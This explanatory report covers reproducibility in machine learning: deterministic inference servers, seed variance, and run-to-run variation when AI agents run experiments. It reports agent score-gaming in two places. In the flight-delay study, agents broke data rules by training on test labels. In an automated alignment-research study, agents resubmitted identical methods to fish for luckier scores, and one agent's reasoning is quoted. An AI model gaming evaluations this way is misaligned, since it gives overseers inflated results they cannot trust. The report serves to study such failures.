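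SGLang's developers built on the same kernels to add a deterministic mode, which a user turns on with one setting when starting the server. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, September 2025) describes a test that ran prompts 50 times in batches of varying size and make-up. The normal mode produced as many as 18 different answers to a prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with the two faster of its three attention kernels. The developers recommended it mainly for debugging and for reproducing results.

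The mode also works above temperature zero. For each candidate token, SGLang computes a random number from a seed with a hash function, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with the same probability as in ordinary sampling. The same prompt and seed always give the same answer, and a different seed can give a different one.

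Gond and colleagues object that this approach slows down every request in a batch for the sake of the few that need exact repetition. In their test, ten ordinary requests and one deterministic request ran at 415 tokens per second in SGLang's deterministic mode, against 931 when all eleven ran normally. Their own system, LLM-42, leaves the fast kernels alone and checks their output afterwards:

1. The server generates a stretch of tokens in the normal way, in whatever batch it has.
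2. It feeds those tokens back through the same model in a checking pass of fixed size, with dummy tokens to fill any gaps. Most kernels add in the same order whenever the input has the same shape, so this pass gives the same result in every run.
3. If the checking pass produces the same tokens, the server sends them to the user, along with one more token from the checking pass.
4. If a token differs, the server keeps the ones before it, takes the checking pass's token at that point, discards the rest and starts generating again from there.
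5. It replaces the stored keys and values with those from the checking pass, since rounding differences in the cache could change later tokens.

Checking tokens is faster than generating them because the GPU can process existing tokens together but has to generate new ones one after another. Checking 32 tokens at a time forced the server to regenerate about 7% of tokens, and checking 256 at a time about 46%, because one mismatch discards everything after it. But a GPU checks short stretches inefficiently, so LLM-42 checks short stretches from several requests in one pass.

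When one request in eleven had to be deterministic, LLM-42 ran at 911 tokens per second, within 3% of normal speed. An evaluation would probably need every request to be deterministic. In that harder case, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. Gond and colleagues tested only one model, with eight billion weights, so the results may differ for larger models.

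Support for exact repetition has grown since those first releases. In September 2025, SGLang's deterministic mode did not cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include many of the largest open models. SGLang's current guide, *Deterministic Inference*, now includes one as an example. vLLM's equivalent page, *Batch Invariance*, lists DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b among its tested models and covers NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. vLLM also fixes the order in which GPUs sharing one model combine their results.

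vLLM still calls the feature a beta version, and it can go wrong. A developer's blog post, monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes a vLLM test that compares two ways of generating the same text with batch invariance turned on. It failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs and passed on other hardware. A researcher who needs exact repeats should check them on the GPUs that will do the work. Even so, someone who has an open model's weights can now usually repeat a temperature-zero evaluation exactly, on the same type of GPU, for perhaps a quarter to two-thirds more computing time.

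### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Rounding differences in generation can also affect training. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Sampler software generates the answers, and separate trainer software updates the weights. On-policy training assumes that the answers came from exactly the model being trained. The sampler and the trainer hold the same weights, but their kernels round differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. The trainer therefore learns from the answers of a slightly different model, which makes the training off-policy.

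The usual correction, importance weighting, multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the trainer's probability for that token to the sampler's. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.52, the weight is 1.04.

Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with eight billion weights on mathematics problems in three ways. In the first run, which did not correct for differences between the sampler and the trainer, the reward (the average score of the answers) collapsed partway through training. Around step 318, the training loss jumped, as did the KL divergence, which measures how far apart the sampler's and trainer's probabilities are. In the second run, which included the correction, the divergence stayed near 0.001 with occasional spikes, and training went smoothly. In the third run, the company made the sampler and the trainer agree to the last bit,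 so the divergence was exactly zero, and training went smoothly without the correction.

The company shows only one run of each kind, which is too few to tell how often uncorrected training collapses or whether a different seed would have avoided it. The experiment also provides no evidence that exact agreement works better than importance weighting, since both prevented the collapse. Exact agreement is a simpler procedure, though, and leaves one less possible cause to check when training fails.

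Making a whole reinforcement learning run repeatable requires changes to the trainer as well as the sampler. LMSYS combined SGLang's seeded sampling with slime, a reinforcement learning program, and two independent runs on Qwen3-8B gave identical curves. For the trainer, LMSYS used an older version of flash attention whose backward pass is deterministic, set PyTorch's deterministic mode, and fixed the method GPUs use to add up their results. Two runs can match even if the sampler and trainer disagree with each other, as long as they disagree in the same way both times. LMSYS listed full agreement between the sampler and trainer as future work.

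### Whether one repeatable answer is what an evaluator needs

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that exact repetition is the wrong goal. They think evaluators should measure the probability distribution a language model assigns to possible answers. They propose replacing bitwise determinism with two other aims. Distributional reproducibility means that the frequencies of different outcomes stay the same across seeds, hardware and batch sizes. Semantic stability means that the meaning stays the same even if the words change. They report that evaluations with one greedy answer per prompt underestimate both what models can do and how often models fail when someone rephrases the prompt.

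A perfectly repeatable test can still give false reassurance, and safety testing is the best example because dangerous answers may be rare. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt in one of every 200 samples. At temperature zero, it would almost certainly give a harmless answer, and asking 1,000 times would return much the same one. Ten sampled answers would have about a 5% chance of including a harmful one, and 1,000 would have about a 99% chance.

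Evidence from sampling above temperature zero also suggests that average scores can be stable when individual answers are not. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each multiple-choice question ten times at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0. At 0.3, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 64.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points between repeats, but it gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on only 79% of the questions. Larger models were more consistent, and Llama-3.3-70B met that threshold on 98% of the questions.

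The objection applies to evaluations that rely on one greedy answer, which a deterministic server does not require. With SGLang's seeded sampling, an evaluator can draw 1,000 different answers with 1,000 seeds, count the harmful ones, and regenerate any of them exactly to study it. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repetition is valuable for debugging, some scientific audits, and regression tests, which check that a software change has not altered a program's behavior. These uses don't depend on what the evaluator measures. If a score drops after a server update, a developer who can repeat the old run exactly can tell whether the update caused the drop.

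Hatta argues that nobody can audit a model with a trillion weights by reading them, so the only possible check is to confirm that the declared inputs produce the declared outputs. An approximate match is less useful, because a small discrepancy could come from rounding or from the provider secretly substituting a cheaper model.

Computing time still favours Joshi and colleagues in one common case, when an evaluator with a fixed budget only wants to know how often a model fails. At SGLang's average overhead, the time needed for 1,000 repeatable answers would produce about 1,340 ordinary ones, and this evaluator should take the extra answers. Exact repetition is worth the extra time when someone will need to reproduce or check particular answers later.

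### Hosted models that change or disappear

Batch-invariant kernels make answers repeatable only if the weights stay the same, which an outsider can't ensure for a hosted model. Joshi and colleagues note that cloud providers may put a new version behind the same model name without announcing it. OpenAI lets users set a seed, but it promises only "mostly consistent" answers and warns that identical requests may give slightly different answers over time. It also returns a code called a system fingerprint, which helps users notice when the system behind the model has changed but doesn't let them restore the old one.

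According to Hydari and Iqbal, a seed usually can't remove variation from batching, routing or model versions in a service that someone else manages. People who run a model themselves may be able to control the numerical routines, software versions and batching. Hatta says that a provider can also withdraw a service or change a model's behaviour in ways its users can't inspect.

A researcher who evaluates a hosted model and gets a different score six months later can't tell from the scores alone whether the model changed. Repeating the evaluation several times on each date would show how much the score varies within a day, and a much larger gap between the two dates would suggest an update. The researcher has to run the first set of repeats while the old version is still available. Saving every response from the original evaluation also lets other people check the scoring after the provider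 withdraws the model, though not whether the model would give those responses again.

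## How much results change when only the random seed changes

Training a model several times with different seeds usually measures seed variance (the spread that comes from changing only the seed) and nondeterminism together. To measure seed variance alone, a researcher turns on deterministic kernels, checks that two runs with the same seed match exactly, then trains with many seeds and calculates the standard deviation of the results. Rounding differences from nondeterminism can often spread results almost as widely as new seeds do.

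### How one bit becomes a different model

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Both runs were deterministic and used the same seeds. In the second run, they changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest step that FP32 allows, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

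Two models that differed by a single bit at the start of training had accuracies 0.18 percentage points apart after one pass through the training data. The gap grew to 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three, when one model was at 41.27% and the other at 30.85%. By the end of training, after 500 passes, the accuracies were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%. But models that start one bit apart still end up giving different labels to about one test image in ten.

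The gap grows because each training step builds on the one before. A difference in one weight slightly changes the model's output, which changes the gradient for every weight, which changes the next step's output further. If a gap of one part in ten billion doubled at every step, it would grow to the size of the weights in about 33 steps, roughly a third of the 98 or so steps that one pass through CIFAR-10 took in this experiment.

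In models with a single layer, a one-bit change never altered a test prediction, because these models have one best set of weights and every run heads towards it. Adding one hidden layer brought back the variation between runs.

Summers and Dinneen then trained 100 models for each source of randomness, varying that source and holding the others fixed.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Images on which two models disagree |
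|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random alterations to images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN's nondeterminism, with all seeds fixed | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The variances of independent sources normally add up. By that rule, the sources in the first four rows would together give a standard deviation of about 0.47 points, but the measured figure is 0.26. Each source seems only to make runs diverge, and the training process then produces nearly all of the spread. A small language model showed the same pattern. Models that trained identically for 50 passes and only then received different random draws varied nearly as much as models that differed from the start.

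Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, multiplied one starting weight by 1.001 and compared the resulting model with an unaltered one. After 128 passes through the training data, the two disagreed on 5.14% of test images, while two models with different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. After short training runs, the figures were 7.0% to 7.5% for the altered weight and about 8.5% for different seeds. Slightly changing one weight therefore had nearly the same effect as changing the seed in long runs, but a somewhat smaller effect in short ones.

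Fixing the seed gives one draw from the distribution of results without removing the spread, and a different GPU or library version may give another. Using the same seed for every experiment also does not make a comparison between two recipes fairer. Changing the learning rate alters the weights at the first step by far more than one bit, and in a long run the two models will drift apart much as if they had different seeds.

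### Ten thousand seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds a run. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a mean of 90.02% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Training 500 seeds for twice as long gave a similar standard deviation of 0.20 points. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, he fine-tuned three pretrained models with 50 seeds each. The standard deviations were about 0.1 points, and the best and worst seeds for each model differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points.

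Picard concludes that outliers are surprisingly easy to find, and he notes that reviewers at selective computer vision conferences often treat half a point on ImageNet as a significant improvement. His outliers, however, are about as extreme as chance would produce. The best and worst of 10,000 draws from a bell curve typically lie 7.7 standard deviations apart, or 1.8 points here, and his gap was 1.82. For 50 draws, the typical gap is 4.5 standard deviations, or about 0.45 points on ImageNet.

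Whether a half-point gap could be luck depends on how the researcher arrived at it. The difference between two unselected single runs of one recipe has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run. On CIFAR-10 that is about 0.33 points, so a half-point gap would appear by chance in roughly one pair in eight. On ImageNet it is about 0.14 points, and the same gap would appear in perhaps one pair in 2,500. Selection is the greater danger on ImageNet. Major vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and researchers adjust their models many times before submitting. Picard argues that these adjustments amount to an unintended search through seeds, even when none of them improves the method. The one-bit result supports him, since any adjustment, however small, gives a new random result.

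### A lucky score or a better model

A high test score could mean that the seed produced a better model, or only that the model did well on those particular test images. To tell which, Jordan trained CIFAR-10 models 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. The longest runs, of 64 passes over the training data, averaged 94.42% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. He split the 10,000 test images into halves and selected the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points, so their high scores came mostly from luck on the images used to select them.

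He explains the spread through a property called calibration. Suppose that a fraction q of all training runs label a certain photograph "cat" and the rest label it "dog". The runs are calibrated if, among all the photographs with that value of q, a fraction q really are cats. The chance that a random run mislabels such a photograph is then

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

For any one photograph, a run is either right or wrong, and the variance of that outcome between runs is q(1 − q), exactly half the error rate. Jordan found that a run's mistakes on different images are nearly independent of each other, so the variance of the whole score is the average of these variances divided by the number of test images, n:

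standard deviation of the score ≈ √(error rate / 2n)

With a 5% error rate, the formula gives a spread of 0.16 points on 10,000 test images and 0.5 points on 1,000. It applies to tasks with two classes, and it matched the measured spread almost perfectly on 511 such tasks that Jordan made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes. With more classes, calibration only sets a lower bound on the variance.

Any variance beyond what independent mistakes would produce must come from real differences in quality between the models. For models trained for 64 passes, these differences had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points in accuracy on the whole population of similar images. For models trained for 4 passes, the standard deviation was 0.52 points, so short or unfinished training does produce models that differ in quality.

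Jordan and Picard therefore measured much the same spread and disagree mainly about what it means. Training once is enough to get a good classifier, because another seed would give an equally good one. But testing whether a new recipe beats an old one still requires comparing scores on a finite test set, and luck affects each score as much as ever. In such a comparison, a 0.2-point difference between a rerun and the original is unremarkable, even if both models are equally accurate on new photographs.

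### Fine-tuning on small datasets

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* covers a less stable case. The team fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model with 340 million weights, 2,100 times on four tasks. They varied only the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer, which holds 0.0006% of the model's weights.

| Task | Training examples | Runs | Standard deviation (points) |
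|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) | 3,700 | 625 | 6.1 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 2,500 | 625 | 6.9 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 8,600 | 625 | 10.1 |
| Whether a film review is positive (SST) | 67,000 | 225 | 0.28 |

The starting weights and the data order contributed about equally to the variation. Much of the spread on the three small tasks came from runs that failed partway and ended up close to always guessing the most common answer. The standard deviation describes such results poorly because the scores form two clusters, one of working models and one of failed ones.

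The best of the 625 runs on RTE scored 77.3%, while other teams had published 70.0% and 70.4% for the same model. Part of that gain is luck of the kind Jordan describes, since the team took the highest of many scores on a validation set of only 277 questions. To see how much of such a gain is real, Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large and the smaller BERT-base 1,000 times each on MRPC. For BERT-base, the seeds in the top 15% on the validation set scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set. For BERT-large, he estimated that the models' real quality varied with a standard deviation of 2.08 points, about ten times the figure for BERT-base.

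He also cites later work by Mosbach and colleagues, which suggests that changes to the training recipe, such as raising the learning rate more gradually at the start and training for longer, can remove much of this instability. Seed variance therefore depends on the recipe, and variance measured with one recipe may be a poor guide to variance with another.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

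The closest evidence on training language models from scratch comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). They trained five sizes of an open language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size on the same English text. The seed set the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions throughout training.

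Average accuracy was largely the same across seeds, and larger models beat smaller ones, as expected. The learning phases also came at similar points in training. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that language model training is largely stable, with two exceptions among the 50 runs. In both, which were at the largest model size, the training loss spiked and accuracy fell sharply.

Two failures in ten runs fit a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so the experiment is too small to estimate precisely how often a 410-million-weight model goes wrong. It does show that a team training one such model could get an unrepresentative one and, without other seeds to compare, would not easily know. The researchers found warning signs in the statistics of the weights, but could predict final performance reliably only after 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The models are also tiny by current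 standards, and the result may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

Individual answers were much less stable than the averages. Agreement between seeds, after allowing for chance, settled at about 0.5 out of 1, which would mean two models choose the same answer about 63% of the time on questions with four equally popular options. Similarly, in an ImageNet test by Summers and Dinneen, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.10 points across 20 runs, yet two models gave different labels to about 21% of the images.

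Average accuracy also varies more between seeds when the test data differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 ImageNet models and estimated how much their real quality varied on several test sets. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings of the same kinds of object, and about 0.18 on two other unusual sets. These are all small numbers, and Jordan does not know why the variation is larger on the unusual sets.

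In a single rerun of a safety experiment, a claim about average accuracy on a large, familiar test set may well hold up, but a claim about how a model answers a particular prompt, or how it behaves in situations unlike its training, depends more on the seed. Tests for emergent misalignment are of the second kind, since they measure how a model trained on code answers questions about betrayal and power.

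### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning had a reputation for wide seed variance well before companies applied it to reasoning models. Much of the early evidence comes from simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two averaged curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a significance test gave p = 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence of a real difference.

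Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of these splits exaggerate the difference, so this p-value does not show how often such a mistake would happen. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) similarly compared two equally good algorithms on HalfCheetah with five seeds each and got p = 0.031. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty comparisons between equally good algorithms should appear significant. According to Colas and colleagues, every paper that Henderson's team reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and some reported only the average of their best runs.

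Some differences between algorithms are large enough to detect despite seed variance. With five seeds per algorithm, Henderson and colleagues measured an average reward on HalfCheetah of 5,037 for DDPG (95% interval 3,664 to 6,574) and 1,255 for TRPO (999 to 1,464). Five seeds were enough to separate these two, but too few to rank PPO and ACKTR, whose intervals overlapped for most of their length.

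One likely reason for the wide spread is that the agent's behaviour produces its training data, whereas an image classifier is trained on the same photographs whatever it has learned. If one seed leads the robot to discover a slightly better way of moving early on, all its later experience differs from that of the other runs.

Companies now train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, and these models also learn from their own output. The robot results don't transfer directly, though, because Henderson's agents were very small networks that started from random weights. A reasoning model starts from pretrained weights that are the same for every seed, which could make results vary less between seeds. But training can also collapse partway, as it did in Thinking Machines Lab's uncorrected run. The robot experiments are a reason to measure seed variance in the training of reasoning models,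 but they don't show how large it is.

### The dispute over fixed seeds

Many researchers fix one seed and report it so that others can repeat the result. Bethard (2022) calls this practice risky in an opinion piece, *We need to talk about random seeds*. He argues that fixing the seed often doesn't make a result repeatable, because libraries have a history of giving different results from the same seed, especially on GPUs. He also argues that a seed is a setting like any other, and that researchers who don't tune it will underestimate what the model can do. Of the 85 language processing papers he reviewed that mentioned random seeds, 24 relied on a single fixed seed.

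Another 24 papers compared models by varying only their seeds, which Bethard also counts as risky. He argues that such a comparison covers only a small part of the range of models an architecture can produce, and that researchers should also vary all the other settings, such as the learning rate. This is sound advice for choosing between architectures, but someone checking a published finding usually wants to know whether one particular recipe produces the claimed result, and varying only the seed tests that.

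Bethard's advice to tune the seed is less well supported. His main example is BERT-large fine-tuning, where Jordan confirmed that some seeds give better models. In Jordan's stable training setups, though, tuning the seed improved the score on the images used for tuning but barely improved it on other images. A researcher can find out which case applies by choosing the best seeds on one half of the test data and checking them on the other half.

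Recorded seeds still help find bugs, because they make regression tests possible on training code as well as on servers. A failed run is also easier to study when someone can replay it. Van der Wal and colleagues released the shuffled data for every seed and about 7,000 saved models, so other researchers can examine the two runs that went wrong and look for the step where the problems began.

These uses require a researcher to record the seed, but not to use only one. A paper can report results from ten seeds, list all ten, and let readers replay any run they doubt.

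## Run-to-run variation when AI agents carry out the experiments

Researchers can repeat an AI agent's experiment in two ways. They can rerun the code the agent delivered, which keeps its choices about the method, how to write and test the code, and when to stop. They can also give the agent the same task again, which lets it choose differently.

An AI agent can do the same work fifty times with no memory of the earlier attempts, so researchers can measure how much its results vary. Human researchers' results would also vary, but a person can't repeat the work without remembering earlier attempts.

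### Executing the code again or repeating the task

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran agents 584 times on their flight-delay task. Each run began with the same working program, trained on 100,000 flights from 2005. The agent could edit the training code and test up to 40 versions on 100,000 flights from 2006. The researchers then scored the program it delivered on a million other 2006 flights that no agent had seen. The starting program scored 0.7148 on AUC, their ranking measure.

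The main comparison paired three agent programs with two language models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. An agent program is the software around the model that controls what the model sees and which tools it can use. The data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine stayed the same across runs. The figures below exclude runs that broke the task's data rules.

| Comparison | Size (AUC) |
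|---|---|
| Executing a delivered program again (typical difference) | 0.0002 |
| Repeating the task with the same pairing (standard deviation) | 0.0107 |
| Best pairing's average minus the worst's | 0.0095 |
| Larger model's average minus a smaller one's, same model family | 0.0091 |
| Average improvement on the starting program | 0.0280 |

Nearly all the variation between runs came from what the agents wrote. Rerunning a program confirms its reported score but doesn't show whether the agent would find an equally good program next time. A seed can't remove this variation either. The runs' seed numbers were only labels that no code read, and the models ran on hosted services that could change during the study.

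Run-to-run variation affects comparisons between agents most. The average of three runs has a standard error of 0.0107 / √3, or about 0.0062, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.0087. The largest gap between two agent programs on the same model was 0.0053. With that gap, comparing three runs of each would put the weaker program ahead about 27% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked every possible set of three runs and found that the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of comparisons, depending on the pairings.

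A single run was enough to detect a larger effect, the average improvement of about 2.6 standard deviations over the starting program. Every run that followed the rules beat that program, though the weakest did so by only 0.0007. The larger model's advantage over the smaller one was less than one standard deviation, so with one run of each, the smaller model would have won 28% of the time.

Rerunning the code also can't show whether a result holds on new data. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained 464 delivered programs, which reproduced their old scores on the 2006 flights almost exactly. On a million flights from 2007, however, the average improvement fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092, and 33 of the 446 programs that followed the rules did worse than the starting program.

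### How small differences grow during an agent's run

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the same kind of variation on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test made up of 500 real problems from software projects. Automated tests check whether an agent's fix works. Researchers usually let an agent try each problem once and report the percentage it solves. Bjarnason and colleagues ran all twelve combinations of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

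For a given combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. A gain of two or three points based on one run of each system may therefore be due to chance.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation between runs. With one of the agent programs, Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its usual temperature, and between 19.8% and 25.2% at temperature zero. The standard deviation at temperature zero was at least as large as at the usual setting in all six comparisons, although ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Batch-dependent inference is one likely cause. The tools an agent uses may be another, because their timing and output can vary.

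Attempts at the same problem usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Attempts by the model DeepSWE-preview diverged at a median of token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature zero. In one example at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B tried twice to add a feature to Django, a web framework, and the two attempts were identical for 93 tokens. In one attempt, the model then wrote "Let me search", searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the other, it wrote "Let me check", searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the problem.

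An agent's early choices, unlike a chatbot's, also determine which files it reads and what results it gets back.

The spread in total scores follows from how often an agent's success on a problem depends on chance. With the second agent program, R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on average at its usual temperature. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that in five attempts it would solve 52.9% of them at least once and 15.5% every time. On the other 37.4%, about 187 problems, it would succeed in some attempts and fail in others. If each of those were a coin toss, the standard deviation of the score would be

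√(187 × 0.25) / 500 ≈ 1.4 points

The measured spread was 1.5. An agent that solved the same problems every time would have no spread, whatever its score. A single run can still reveal large differences. Devstral-2, a third model, averaged 63.5% with one agent program and 34.9% with the other, a gap of about 20 standard deviations.

In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, partly because many of the problems it audited had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. These faults make the scores a poor guide to how well a model writes software, but the differences between runs are still real, because the same tests graded all ten runs of each combination. A corrected benchmark might have a somewhat larger or smaller spread.

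### Choosing the best of many scores

Agents can also try many methods quickly and keep the one that scores highest. This increases the effect of chance, because selecting the highest score favors methods that had lucky runs.

Suppose an agent tries 150 methods that are all equally good, and each score includes some random error that follows a bell curve. Any one score has about a 0.47% chance of landing more than 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The chance that at least one of the 150 does so is

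1 − (1 − 0.0047)^150 ≈ 0.5

If all the methods are equally good, the best-scoring one will typically look about 2.6 standard deviations better than average. The figure is 0.8 for three methods and 1.5 for ten.

In practice, some methods really are better than others, and the winner's lead is partly luck and partly quality. If both follow bell curves, the share of the lead that comes from luck is, on average,

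noise variance / (noise variance + quality variance)

When noise and real quality vary equally, half of the winner's lead will disappear when someone scores the winner again. When the standard deviation of quality is three times that of noise, only a tenth of the lead will disappear.

The flight-delay task is a favourable case for running an agent several times and keeping the best program. With a million test flights, the error in each score was about 0.0005, roughly a twentieth of the spread between programs, so a program that scored higher was better on flights from that year. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated the effect of running an agent three times, discarding any program that broke the rules, and keeping the one with the best score on the flights the agents could use. On the hidden flights, the median program kept this way scored 0.0081 higher than the median from a single attempt,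 and ten attempts raised the gain to 0.0136. Three runs are therefore a good way to get a better program, even though they are too few to rank two agents. On the 2007 flights, however, the gain from three attempts shrank to 0.0022.

Picking the highest-scoring run can also mean picking one that cheated. Ten of the 312 runs in the main comparison broke the data rules. Five trained on labelled flights that the agents were supposed to use only for testing, and five calculated features from the batch of flights they were scoring. The seven highest scores in the comparison all came from these ten runs. The best of them scored 0.8293, while the best program that followed the rules scored 0.7695.

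### Automated researchers that fix alignment failures

Selection has mattered most in alignment research at Anthropic, where agents propose and test far more methods than people could. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

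A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks for the failure. For each benchmark, it calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve on at least one benchmark. The agents tried between 151 and 221 methods for nine of the failures, and 44 for reward hacking. The share of the gap closed by the winning methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

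Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. Their benchmarks have about 200 test examples on average. A method that raises a model's score from 50% to 75% on such a benchmark closes half the gap to 100%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points of the gap. Combining four such benchmarks reduces the error to about 3 points. By this rough calculation, the best of 150 equally good methods would appear to close about 8 points more of the gap than it really does. Differences between training seeds would add to this bias.

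A bias of 8 points would barely affect the conclusion for deception, where the winner closed 82% of the gap, but it would be a large part of the result for sycophancy.

Some agents tried to exploit the noise. After the experiments, other Claude models read all 1,601 trajectories, which record what the agents did and thought while working on each method. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of them (2.4%) for cheating, including 26 in which the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. "It's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model," one agent reasoned, "which makes replication the rational move." One of these repeats reached the top three on its leaderboard, but no cheating attempt became a winning method.

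Running a method several times and reporting the average would have been good practice, but the agents were cheating because they intended to keep only the highest score. Excluding the cheaters still leaves a similar bias, because an agent that tries 150 different methods in good faith also ends up with the highest of 150 noisy scores.

### Checks on the winning methods

Retesting the winner on something that was not used to choose it corrects for selection. Chen and colleagues did this in several ways.

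For each failure, they held out one benchmark that the agents never saw. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. A score that was high only because of luck on the original test questions would not carry over to different ones. For further tests, they chose whichever of the leading methods did best on the held-out benchmark, which reintroduced a small amount of selection bias. Their final test was Petri, an automated tool that converses with a model and tries to provoke bad behaviour, because they had not used it to choose the methods. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length.

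They also used the selected methods to train other models, 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements persisted. A held-out benchmark can't rule out a lucky training run because it tests the same trained weights. If the original run happened to produce an unusually good model, that model may also do well on the new questions. Training a different model starts again with new weights, so the effect is unlikely to depend on one lucky run, but its size on the original model remains uncertain.

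Rerunning the agents' winning methods with fresh seeds would settle that, but the study reports no such runs. It did train a model with three seeds on each of the 30 ideas it collected from 28 human safety researchers for comparison with the agents. At 30 minutes of training each, three new runs of all ten winners would take about 15 GPU-hours, plus scoring time. Averaging each method's new scores, without the original one, would give an unbiased estimate of how well it works.

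One of the study's own results suggests that methods at the top of the leaderboard may be little safer than those in the middle. Chen and colleagues used Petri to test methods from different parts of the ranking, on a scale where lower scores are safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop being informative above a certain level, or that small models can't become much safer with so little training. Luck in the ranking would produce the same pattern, and four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell these explanations apart.

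Noise can also hide damage done by a method. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the model's score on a test of general ability fell clearly below its original range. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. On a test of following instructions, the winning methods lowered the score in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, but ten out of ten would be very unlikely if the methods did no harm. Some of the ten cases share an original model, so they are not fully independent. Even so, the consistent falls are stronger evidence of a real loss than a single result within the margin of error is evidence that there was none.

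### Repeating a whole search

Repeating an automated researcher's search may produce a different winner. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 82% of the gap in the search shown in its summary and an average of 85% across several searches, so that result looks stable. The study also compared 30 searches that began with a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well.

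Other conclusions rest on one search each. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' set-up one at a time to see which mattered. The full set-up closed 23.3% of the gap, compared with 17.1% without the forum where agents share results, and 29.4% without internet access but with a prepared summary of earlier research. They found that repeating the same set-up changed the result by more than these differences, so they call the ranking "suggestive".

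### The weak-to-strong study

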